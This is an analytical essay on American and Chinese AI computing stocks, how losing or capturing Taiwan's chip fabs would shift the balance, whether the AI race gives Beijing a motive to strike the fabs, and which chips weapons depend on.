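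Much of the American stock of AI processors is used for work other than building advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and smaller companies' models. If new chips stopped coming, the leading American labs could roughly double their computing power by taking over processors from other users, though this would harm those users considerably.

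### How fast the stock grows and wears out

The total AI computing power ever sold tripled in 2025, reaching 20 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count (Stanford HAI's figure was 17.1 million). Two-thirds of it was therefore less than a year old at the end of the year.

Growth has since slowed a little. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 2025 added 13 million H100-equivalents and 2026 adds 2.5 times as many, total capacity will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026, 2.7 times the year before. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used chip sales to calculate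 a similar figure, 2.6-fold growth in a year.

Li's title refers to a second measure, which estimates how much work AI agents can do on the chips, taking into account memory and the connections between chips. This measure grew much faster than the number of H100-equivalents, which counts only theoretical 8-bit arithmetic. Since most of the new chips went to the United States, H100-equivalents may understate the US lead in running agents.

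Such growth is unlikely to last even without a war. Europe 2031 forecasts that the yearly growth of AI computing power, measured in gigawatts, will fall from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV machines limits chip production.

Chips also take time to install. If they start running three months after the sale, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were. On these figures, the computing power in use would keep rising for some months after the fabs stopped, by between a quarter and two-thirds, as technicians installed the chips already sold. Most of this increase would be American.

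AI processors last several years, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls their exact lifetime controversial. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because new ones far outnumber them. If the stock triples every year, only a ninth of it is more than two years old. Retired chips could no longer be ignored once supply stopped, because no new chips would replace them. But the stock would still be young then, and much of it would probably still work around 2030.

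### A simple model

A country's stock next year equals what survives of this year's stock plus the new processors it gets:

S(next year) = (1 − w) × S(this year) + F

Here S is the stock, w is the fraction that wears out or is destroyed during the year, and F is the flow. Suppose the fabs stop at the end of 2026, and call the world's stock at that moment 100 points, so that one point is about half a million H100-equivalents. The United States has 72 points and China has 10, a ratio of 7.2 to 1.

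China's 10 points may be slightly too high. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 3 percent of the computing power the world is adding this year, so China's share is falling unless imports or other Chinese designers make up the difference. Starting China at 8 points would raise the first ratio to 9 but would hardly change when it would catch up, because the gap would be 64 points instead of 62.

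The first case is deliberately harsh on the United States, which adds no computing power after the fabs stop. No chips wear out, and China adds 5 points in the first year, which brings it to 15 and lowers the US-to-China ratio to 4.8. If China adds another 5 in the second year, the ratio falls to 3.6. If it instead doubles its output every year, adding 5, 10, 20 and 40 points, it has 85 after four years, more than the United States.

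Five points is too high a starting figure. It equals 2.5 million H100-equivalents a year, almost three times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and roughly two-fifths of Huawei's output this year uses foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Two points, or one million H100-equivalents from all Chinese designers, seems more realistic. If that doubled every year, China would make 2 million in 2028 and 8 million in 2030. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei with Chinese HBM alone is about 1 million in 2028, and its optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million. For a country at peace, annual doubling therefore looks somewhat fast for 2028 and fairly cautious for 2030. In a war, China's fabs would also have to do without Japanese photoresist and foreign spare parts.

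The assumption that the United States adds nothing is too pessimistic after the first year or two. TSMC planned its first Phoenix fab for about 30,000 wafers a month. If a quarter of these went to AI chips, that would be 90,000 wafers a year. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies of 800 square millimetres, so if 70 percent of them worked, each wafer would yield about 21 two-die processors. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per processor, roughly the performance of Nvidia's B300, the fab would provide 4.7 million H100-equivalents a year, or nearly 10 points.

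A quarter of one fab would produce almost five times China's assumed first-year output. But Arizona cannot yet package the dies, so a cautious version of the example gives the United States 0 points in the first year, 5 in the second and 10 in each later year.

The table shows the American stock divided by the Chinese one under each pair of assumptions. China's output doubles every year in all four columns.

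| Years after the fabs stop | China starts at 5, US adds nothing | China starts at 5, with Arizona | China starts at 2, US adds nothing | China starts at 2, with Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Even a large error in the estimate of Huawei's present output would change the date when China catches up with the United States by only a year or two. If China starts by adding *a* points a year and doubles that amount every year, it adds *a* × (2ⁿ − 1) points in *n* years. If the United States adds nothing, China needs 62 points to catch up, which takes log₂(1 + 62/*a*) years. That is 3.7 years if it starts at 5 points, 5 years at 2 points and 6 years at 1 point.

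The growth rate has a much bigger effect. Starting from 2 points, China would catch up in about seven years if its output grew by half each year, and in 31 years if its output didn't grow at all. CXMT could plausibly increase its HBM capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. If all Chinese output grew at that rate, China would catch up in the sixth year.

Wear helps China slightly because it shrinks the larger American stock by more. If each country lost a tenth of its processors every year and the United States added none, after four years the American stock would have fallen to 47 points and the Chinese stock would be about 34. China would then overtake the United States during the fifth year, whereas without wear it would only draw level at the end of that year.

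### Five cases

The table below compares different outcomes from the same starting stocks. China's own output starts at 2 points and doubles, and the United States gets the Arizona output described above, unless the case rules either of them out. In peace, both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year. China keeps everything the captured fabs produce, which is 40 points a year, or about a quarter of what the whole world would add in the first year of peace.

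| Case | Ratio after one year | Ratio after three years | American stock after three years | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 7.2 | 7.2 | About 1,100 | Export controls, and how fast data centres get electricity |
| Taiwan's output lost | 6.0 | 3.6 | 87 | American packaging and Chinese memory |
| Korean memory lost too | 6.0 | 3.0 | 72 | Other memory for American chips |
| Fabs captured and working | 1.4 | 0.6 | 87 | Foreign parts, service and memory |
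| Fabs on both sides destroyed | 7.2 | 7.2 | 72 | Wear, and attacks on data centres |

Assuming that American and Chinese computing power would grow at the same rate in peacetime is a simplification. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the United States has between 3 and 17 times as much as China. The United States also has to find power for the chips it buys. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate from a financial model that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Such a delay would also move the United States from first to fifth in their ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. American companies would probably own many of the processors that went to those countries instead, so the delay would change where the chips are located more than it would help China.

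Losing Taiwan would remove most of the advanced wafers and nearly all of the CoWoS packaging, two of the three inputs to AI processors that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks (the third is high-bandwidth memory). After a year, the United States would still have six times as much computing power as China, but it would have given up a lot of growth. After another year of peace, it would have had almost 16 times as much as China, if it received 78 percent of the world's new chips and China had only its own output. After three years without Taiwan's output, the United States would have 87 points of computing power, compared with about 1,100 in peace, or 576 if its stock only doubled each year.

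**Korean memory lost too.** A war that spread to South Korea could stop SK Hynix and Samsung, and Samsung's Korean fabs would be lost as well. Micron would then be the only large source of HBM outside China, and it would lose its plants in Taiwan. The table assumes for simplicity that American additions then stay at zero, though in practice designers could fit some processors with slower memory, as Huawei does. The first-year ratio is the same as in the previous case, because the United States would have had no packaging for the dies anyway. The loss of Korea would begin to reduce American additions in the second year, when packaging plants might otherwise have opened.

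**If China captured the fabs in working order**, it could draw level with the United States by getting 62 points of new computing power, only about two-fifths of what the world would add in the first year of peace. This is the only case in which China could overtake the United States within two years. But the 40 points a year in the table would require foreign companies to keep servicing the fabs and Korean companies to keep supplying HBM.

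China would gain less if it had working fabs but only its own HBM. In 2028, that memory would support about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 9 million (18 points) if Chinese designers could use TSMC's processes to match Nvidia's expected ninefold advantage in computing power per gigabyte. They would first have to redesign their processors for those processes, which takes years.

**If the fabs on both sides were destroyed**, neither side could add computing power, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would stay the same while both stocks slowly wore out. Data centres would then be the only computing targets left. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attack that destroyed a third of the American stock and none of China's would cut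 the ratio from 7.2 to 4.8, the same effect as China adding 5 points to its own stock.

### What others expect

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* comes closest to the result for the loss of Taiwan's output. It argues that a conflict would slow AI progress everywhere, but the United States might keep a good part of its lead because China also gets much of its computing power from Taiwan and would lose access to American chips. The author is "pretty uncertain", and thinks the balance depends on how quickly American production grows relative to China's. That is a fair description from the fourth year on. In the first three years, the American head start is so large that China would need captured fabs, or far higher output than anyone forecasts, to overcome it.

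The post's author guesses in a footnote that the larger American stock of chips might be an advantage if China disabled American fabs, for instance with cyberattacks, and the United States retaliated against Chinese ones. The arithmetic supports this as long as the data centres survive.

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a disruption in Taiwan would hurt the United States more than China if China became independent of Taiwanese manufacturing much sooner. This is true of the flow of new chips, and in a narrow sense China is already ahead, since Huawei can have its processors made and packaged at home. But independence is not worth much at a low level of output, because Chinese fabs adding two points a year would take a long time to make up for a gap of 62.

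A more pessimistic forum post from 2025, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, simulates how an invasion would affect two fictional companies, one American and one Chinese, from the AI 2027 scenario. The American company starts with about nine times as much computing power. An invasion in November 2026 then cuts the supply of new American chips to between 5 and 7.5 percent of the former world market, and by late 2028 the two companies have performed the same total number of calculations.

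The simulation's assumption about American computing power is reasonable. Between 5 and 7.5 percent of the world's additions in a year of peace would be 8 to 11 points, about what a quarter of the first Phoenix fab might supply. But the assumption about China is unreasonable, because the Chinese company's computing power keeps growing fivefold a year after the invasion, as if its supply were unaffected. For China as a whole, that would mean adding 40 points in the first year, or 20 million H100-equivalents, when Huawei is expected to make 880,000 in 2026. The post also projected that the Chinese company would catch up by January 2031 even without a war, but the American share of new computing power has risen since the post was published.

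The semiconductor analyst Claus Aasholm thinks China might gain by destroying the fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*. He puts Taiwan's share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 22 percent, South Korea's at 28 percent and China's at 12 percent. If Taiwan and South Korea lost their capacity, he says, China would have about a third of what was left and would be the largest chipmaker in the world. On his figures, China's share would be 24 percent (12 out of the remaining 50), so he must be assuming some growth.

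More importantly, he counts chips of every kind. His argument is plausible for the older chips used in cars and appliances. China makes these in large numbers, and being their main surviving supplier could bring it money and influence. But the argument has little bearing on AI processors. If Taiwan and South Korea both stopped making chips, China could become the world's largest chipmaker and, on the figures above, still have only a third of America's AI computing power three years later.

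These forecasts all assume that the fabs either stop for good or fall into Chinese hands. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers another case, in which the fabs survive and the two sides bargain over them. China might blockade Taiwan or seize some of its outlying islands, and Washington might loosen export controls, or even share TSMC's or ASML's technology, in return for peace. It suggests that an American government that didn't take advanced AI seriously might not see this as much of a concession. China would then get part of Taiwan's chip output without running a captured fab, and foreign suppliers would have no reason to stay away. The United States would also be buying chips again, so the ratio of computing power between the two countries would depend on how the settlement divided the chips.

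## Does the AI race give China a reason to strike the fabs?

Destroying Taiwan's fabs would stop most of the growth in America's AI computing power, though China would still not overtake the United States for several years. Some analysts fear that Beijing could come to see this as worth a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be relatively weaker later. If they are right, America's dependence on the fabs puts Taiwan in danger.

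### The argument in five premises

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, researchers at CSIS and Georgetown University, gave a full version of the argument in August 2025. It rests on five premises:

1. Advanced AI may give the country that leads in it decisive economic and military advantages.
2. The American lead depends on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.
3. American export controls deny China those chips.
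4. The American lead may soon become too large for China to close.
5. New fabs in the United States will gradually make an attack on Taiwan less useful.

Chinese leaders who believed all five would have a reason to act soon, since taking Taiwan would unify the country and slow American AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the political calendar adds to the danger. The Communist Party congress in late 2027 may be Xi Jinping's last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028.

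They also say that political motives will matter most to Beijing. They consider it debatable whether Xi thinks the world will soon have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. China's weak economy and corruption in its armed forces are further reasons for caution. So they claim that AI could strengthen a motive China already has, which is much easier to defend than the claim that AI alone would cause a war.

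### How the premises look in late 2026

AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. This progress makes large economic effects more likely, but the claim that AI would give a country a decisive military advantage is much stronger. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A government can, for example, disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all, or mainly put destructive tools into more hands.

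An AI advantage that left China's nuclear deterrent intact could still worry Beijing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure. Such an advantage might decide a war over Taiwan, so China's nuclear weapons don't entirely remove its motive to strike the fabs.

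The American lead in computing power depends on Taiwan, but the lead in models is much smaller. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick already put the best Chinese models only a few months behind. In a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao wrote that the gap, generally measured in months, had apparently narrowed since May. Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, had alarmed Washington and Wall Street. In December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put Moonshot's newest model about three months behind the best commercially available American models.

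The gap in models is surprisingly small, given that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies may be using their chips more efficiently, and American companies accuse them of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. With the gap this small, Chinese leaders currently have little reason to think they are falling hopelessly behind. That could change if AI systems took over most AI research, because the country with more chips could run more of these systems.

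Being only three months behind might also tempt Beijing to strike the fabs, in the hope of pulling ahead while American computing power stopped growing. But a year after losing Taiwan's output, the United States would still have about six times as much computing power as China, so China could pull ahead only if it kept doing much more with each chip.

Export controls are now only part of what keeps AI chips out of China, since Beijing itself seems to have held up the H200 sales that Washington approved. According to Hsiao, Chinese regulators are also weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. She argues that such a ban would make little sense if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip production.

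That is a good argument against China wanting to capture the fabs, but not against it wanting to deprive the United States of them, which it might. If anything, a more self-reliant China would lose less from a strike on the fabs.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chips before 2030, and TSMC's timetable for Arizona still supports that forecast. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that new fabs will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

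The opportunity to hurt the United States is therefore closing, but slowly. China also has a reason to wait, because its own chip production is growing. By 2030 it might have several times today's domestic output to fall back on. It isn't clear whether American or Chinese production would grow faster in the meantime, which weakens the claim that China must act soon.

### What a strike would have to achieve

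Suppose Chinese leaders believe there is a probability *p* that the United States will gain a decisive lead in AI if they wait, and a probability *q* that it will do so even if they destroy the fabs. Let D be the harm they expect from such a lead and C the cost of the war. Slowing American AI would justify the attack by itself only if

(p − q) × D > C

A strike that cut the probability from 20 percent to 10 percent would be worthwhile only if D were more than ten times C. If it cut the probability only to 18 percent, D would have to be more than fifty times C. C would include the loss of perhaps a tenth of China's output in the first year, the casualties, and a serious risk of war with the United States. A leader who expected American AI to end Communist Party rule might still consider a strike worthwhile, but only if they believed it would work.

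A strike on the fabs would take effect slowly, because American companies would keep the processors they already had. If decisive AI were a year away, the strike would probably come too late. If it were ten years away, fabs elsewhere would have replaced much of the lost output. A strike would make the most sense to someone who expects decisive AI in roughly two to six years, thinks it will need far more computing power than exists today, and is fairly confident of both.

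A strike on the fabs might also raise *q* instead of lowering it, because Washington would probably respond to an attack on Taiwan by treating AI as a military programme and directing the surviving chips to it.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which the race for AGI might lead to war. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely to start as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. If they are right, the country more tempted to attack would be the one that got AGI first, which is more likely to be the United States.

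RAND published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. As quoted in the newsletter Import AI, it finds an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the first country to develop it to stay ahead. The four factors it names are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the attacker's likely losses, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. For Taiwan, the shift in power and the effectiveness of an attack are doubtful, and China's losses would be very high. I worry about the belief that conflict is inevitable more as a general reason to attack than as a reason to attack over AI, and a Chinese leader who held it might well choose a moment when American AI would suffer most.

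### Thompson's remedy, and the case for keeping the controls

In February 2025, six months before Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who favours selling chips to China, made a similar argument in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He argued that China has waited because its military and industrial strength grows every year relative to America's. But waiting would no longer benefit China if the United States were developing AI that mattered in war while China was cut off, so export controls would be most dangerous if they succeeded.

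Thompson's January 2026 Stratechery article, *TSMC Risk*, points out that Chinese missiles could destroy the fabs without an invasion. Such a strike would be much easier than a landing, but China would be bombing people it claims as its own citizens and risking war with the United States without gaining control of the island.

Thompson's remedy is to make China need TSMC again. The United States would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best processors. It would also tighten the export ban on chipmaking machines, so that SMIC could not take TSMC's place, and subsidise Intel's foundry and new American fabs for older chips. Thompson admits that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", and he calls parts of it distasteful or even dangerous.

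Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He worries about what China would do with the chips. He may be right, but that doesn't address Thompson's argument that withholding them could provoke an attack.

At a congressional hearing in September 2025, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called for tighter export controls and a second CHIPS Act to expand American chipmaking, according to Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan*. If this worked, the United States would keep its lead and depend less on Taiwan. But controls take effect within months and fabs take years to build, so China would be cut off from advanced chips for years while the fabs in Taiwan were still worth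 attacking.

Better defences could help during those years. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future and that both governments had to strengthen deterrence (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He worried that Taiwan might underinvest in asymmetric defence, meaning fairly cheap weapons, such as sea mines and mobile missiles, that can inflict heavy losses on an invader. These weapons would do more against a landing than against missiles aimed at the fabs.

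Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy the chips is a bigger problem for Thompson's remedy than any of these replies. Letting Huawei use TSMC would do more to restrain Beijing than a single large sale of Nvidia processors, because processors already in Chinese data centres would keep working after an attack, while Huawei's orders would end with the fabs. But Huawei's use of TSMC is the part of the plan that Chinese regulators are considering banning.

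### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* was written by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. A state that came close would have to expect others to sabotage its project, which should deter it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

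Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions a state could take, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The next rung is physical attacks on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The proposal includes chip factories among the targets for covert sabotage, which insiders might carry out. A hidden fault that lowered TSMC's yields would fit the proposal fairly well, but bombing the fabs would not. Under the proposal, states should distinguish dangerous AI projects from ordinary services, and both use Taiwan's chips. Bombing the fabs also wouldn't stop a project that already had its processors.

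*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that the threat is credible. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that it is not obvious when an attack would be justified. This objection applies less to Taiwan's fabs, which stand in a few clusters near the Chinese coast and outside American territory. If China wanted to slow American AI by force, they would be the easiest large target. But destroying them would slow American AI only gradually, so China would have to attack early, when it had the least evidence that American AI was dangerous.

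Hendrycks and colleagues expect an invasion of Taiwan to damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and think it could give China a decisive advantage. They are right that the United States would lose far more new chips. But a decisive Chinese advantage is much less likely, at least for the first few years, because of the processors already installed in America. They recommend building advanced fabs in other countries, which would also make Taiwan's fabs a less valuable target.

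### Taiwan in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines how the race might look from inside the American and Chinese governments. The scenario follows two fictional rivals, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and Taiwan comes up three times before the story reaches September 2027.

| Date in the scenario | China's position | What happens over Taiwan |
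|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 12% of the world's AI computing power, and models six months behind | Party members discuss a blockade or an invasion |
| February 2027 | It steals OpenBrain's newest model, and Washington retaliates with cyberattacks | Both sides move forces around the island |
| August 2027 | 10% of the computing power, and two months behind | Hawks urge action against Taiwan, which still supplies over 80% of American AI chips |

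By August 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast as it would be with people alone, and DeepCent's 10 times as fast. At OpenBrain's speed, two months of work equals about four years at the old pace, so Chinese leaders could become frightened even though their models are only two months behind.

Yet China does not attack Taiwan in these months. It steals the American model, concentrates its chips in one protected site, and tries to interest Washington in an arms control treaty. Real leaders would have similar options that are much less drastic than a war, and would probably try them first. In the scenario, the treaty overtures fail, which strengthens the hawks' case.

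In a rival scenario, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China invades in late 2026, a year or two earlier than planned, because it is short of computing power. No invasion had happened by early December. That is only weak evidence against the argument in general, since both scenarios are fiction and can show only how AI might lead to a war, not how likely one is.

### What Chinese leaders say and plan

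Public evidence about Chinese leaders' views of AI is limited, but most of it suggests that they care more about using AI widely than about winning a race to AGI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should be self-reliant in AI and direct it towards practical applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, set targets for spreading AI through the economy by 2027 and 2030. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing may be betting that the excitement about AGI is overblown. According to IAPS, many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

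However, Defense One reported in 2025 that Chinese state media increasingly expected human-level AI by 2029. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny China had limited computing power. So Chinese leaders surely know about the shortage, but no public statement connects it with a plan to attack Taiwan. They might make that connection in secret discussions.

Chinese leaders discuss Taiwan in terms of sovereignty. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and before Trump had left the building, state media reported that Xi had called "the Taiwan question" the most important issue in their countries' relations and warned of conflict if they mishandled it. The two leaders also agreed that AI safety measures were important, and their governments planned a first official dialogue on AI for September. Xi visited the United States that month, according to Lin (2026), in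 *Xi's Trump visit puts Taiwan's AI boom in crossfire*.

Hsiao concludes that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington, since Xi had already tied his personal legacy to gaining the island. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI would be the main cause of an attack, but a weaker one to the idea that AI could affect the timing. A government that already intends to take Taiwan someday might care a good deal about when an attack would hurt the United States most.

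American rhetoric could influence that choice. On 14 May, during the summit, The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) called the island "the factory floor for U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" and argued that Trump should not bargain over it. Arguments like this are meant to strengthen American support for Taiwan, but Beijing can also learn from them how much damage a strike could do. Import AI describes a similar dilemma in warning governments about powerful AI, since leaders who believe the warnings may be more willing to attack.

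### Forecasts of an invasion or a blockade

Much of the discussion centres on 2027. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. Xi has ordered his forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his forces still used 2027 as a deadline for their own preparations, not as a forecast, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

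American officials now think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They point to delays in China's military preparations, which anti-corruption purges have made worse, and to Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election, but they think China may consider force if President Lai's party wins again. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that the talk about 2027 causes needless panic.

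Analysts tend to think a blockade is more likely than an invasion. In *The 2027 PLA Centenary Celebration*, Chanu and Clark (2025) expected a quarantine followed by a blockade. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a Swedish review of forecasts and scenarios from UI, also found that some form of blockade was the most likely use of force.

| Date of forecast | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
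| March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Many analysts see at least a 10% chance of an invasion within a decade |
| November 2025 | Chanu and Clark | Invasion by 2027 unlikely, quarantine and then blockade likely |
| October 2026 | American officials, in The Straits Times | Invasion before 2028 unlikely, more risk afterwards |
| Undated | UI | Blockade the most likely use of force |

If the risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year, and a 30 percent chance is about 3.5 percent a year. The risk is probably not constant, since the American officials expect it to rise after Taiwan's 2028 election, when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect the United States to still depend heavily on Taiwan's fabs.

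A war could easily begin for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the election or the state of China's armed forces, and still stop the supply of chips. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises AI forecasters for leaving out this possibility. A forecast that assumes American computing power will keep growing through 2030 also assumes, usually implicitly, that there will be no war or long blockade before then.

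## Which chips weapons need

Weapons already built have their chips inside them, so losing TSMC's supply could affect only repairs and new production. New weapons rarely need chips made with the newest processes. *Securing Defense-Critical Supply Chains*, a Department of Defense review from February 2022, lists defence as a main user of chips at 10 nm and above, including those older than 90 nm. Below 10 nm, it lists only consumer electronics and advanced computing. Commentators often claim that losing TSMC would disarm the United States, which is more plausible for some older chips that TSMC also makes. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would lose Chinese parts as well.

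### Inside a missile, a fighter, a satellite and a drone

A Javelin anti-tank missile contains more than 200 chips. Most do simple jobs, such as regulating power or reading sensors, and would barely benefit from smaller transistors. Building 4,000 Javelins a year would take about 800,000 chips, less than a millionth of the nearly one trillion sold worldwide each year. Some missile guidance, radar and aircraft electronics also use silicon carbide, which tolerates high voltages and temperatures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

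The F-35's radar sends and receives through more than a thousand small modules. Their amplifiers use gallium arsenide, which handles high radio frequencies better than silicon. Northrop Grumman builds the radar and has American fabs for such chips, so TSMC matters little here. Taiwan matters somewhat more, because Skyworks, the largest American producer of gallium arsenide chips, also uses a Taiwanese foundry, WIN Semiconductors, according to The Diplomat's *How Taiwan Underwrites the US Defense Industrial Complex* (2021).

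The F-35's computers depend more directly on TSMC. They use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs suit weapons makers, who need only a few thousand chips and would otherwise have to pay for a custom design. Xilinx, now part of AMD, invented the FPGA and supplies parts for the F-35 and for satellites. TSMC and another Taiwanese foundry, UMC, make most of Xilinx's wafers.

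Satellites need protection from radiation, which can corrupt stored data or destroy a circuit. Many American spacecraft run on the RAD750, a hardened version of a processor that Apple used in its computers in the late 1990s. Some newer satellites also carry radiation-tolerant FPGAs, and TSMC makes the most advanced of these.

Cheap drones use consumer electronics. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Russia's Geran-2 attack drone, based on the Iranian Shahed, carries a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and two modems from the Chinese company ZTE. Broadcom designs the Raspberry Pi's main processor and relies on TSMC to make its chips. A cheap drone may therefore rely more on TSMC than a satellite's main computer does, but many other small computers could replace the Raspberry Pi.

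| System | Main chips | Process | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin missile | Power, sensor and control chips | Probably old nodes for the most part | Many companies, with no public list |
| F-35 radar | Gallium arsenide amplifiers | Silicon node labels don't apply | Northrop Grumman and other American companies |
| F-35 computers | FPGAs, among others | 7 to 90 nm across Xilinx's range | TSMC and UMC |
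| Satellite computer | RAD750 | 150 or 250 nm | BAE Systems, in the United States |
| Geran-2 drone | Raspberry Pi processor | 16 to 40 nm, depending on the model | TSMC, for Broadcom |

### Why designers keep old chips

According to the Department of Defense, most American weapons take 10 to 15 years to design and field, and then serve for another 10 to 30. Chipmakers introduce a new node about every two and a half years. If a weapon took 12 years to field and engineers chose its chips at the start, those chips would be about five nodes behind when it entered service.

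Upgrading a weapon's chips later is expensive because engineers have to repeat the tests that certify the weapon as safe and reliable. The chips may have to work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius and survive the shock of a launch or years in orbit. Older designs with larger transistors often withstand radiation better, since a stray particle is less likely to disturb the larger charge they hold.

Eventually the manufacturer stops making the chip. The Pentagon may then buy enough to last for the rest of the weapon's life. Its microelectronics agency, DMEA, can also license an old process and run it in-house as the "supplier of last resort", according to a Department of Defense budget document for 2015. In a war, these stocks and small production lines would help only with chips whose shortage someone had foreseen.

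### Trusted suppliers, and the chips TSMC makes

Government purchases once made up most of the demand for American chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The Pentagon estimates that defence now accounts for 1 to 2 percent of the American market. Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors* puts the Pentagon's share of world demand at about 1 percent. Chipmakers therefore have little reason to keep a production line open for the Pentagon in peacetime. In a war the small share would help, because the government can legally put defence orders first, and filling them would take few chips from other buyers.

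The Pentagon wants its most sensitive chips to come from suppliers it has checked for risks such as spying and sabotage. It set up the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004 and gave IBM a ten-year contract as its only secure foundry, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). IBM transferred its fabs in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, an American company now majority-owned by an Emirati state fund.

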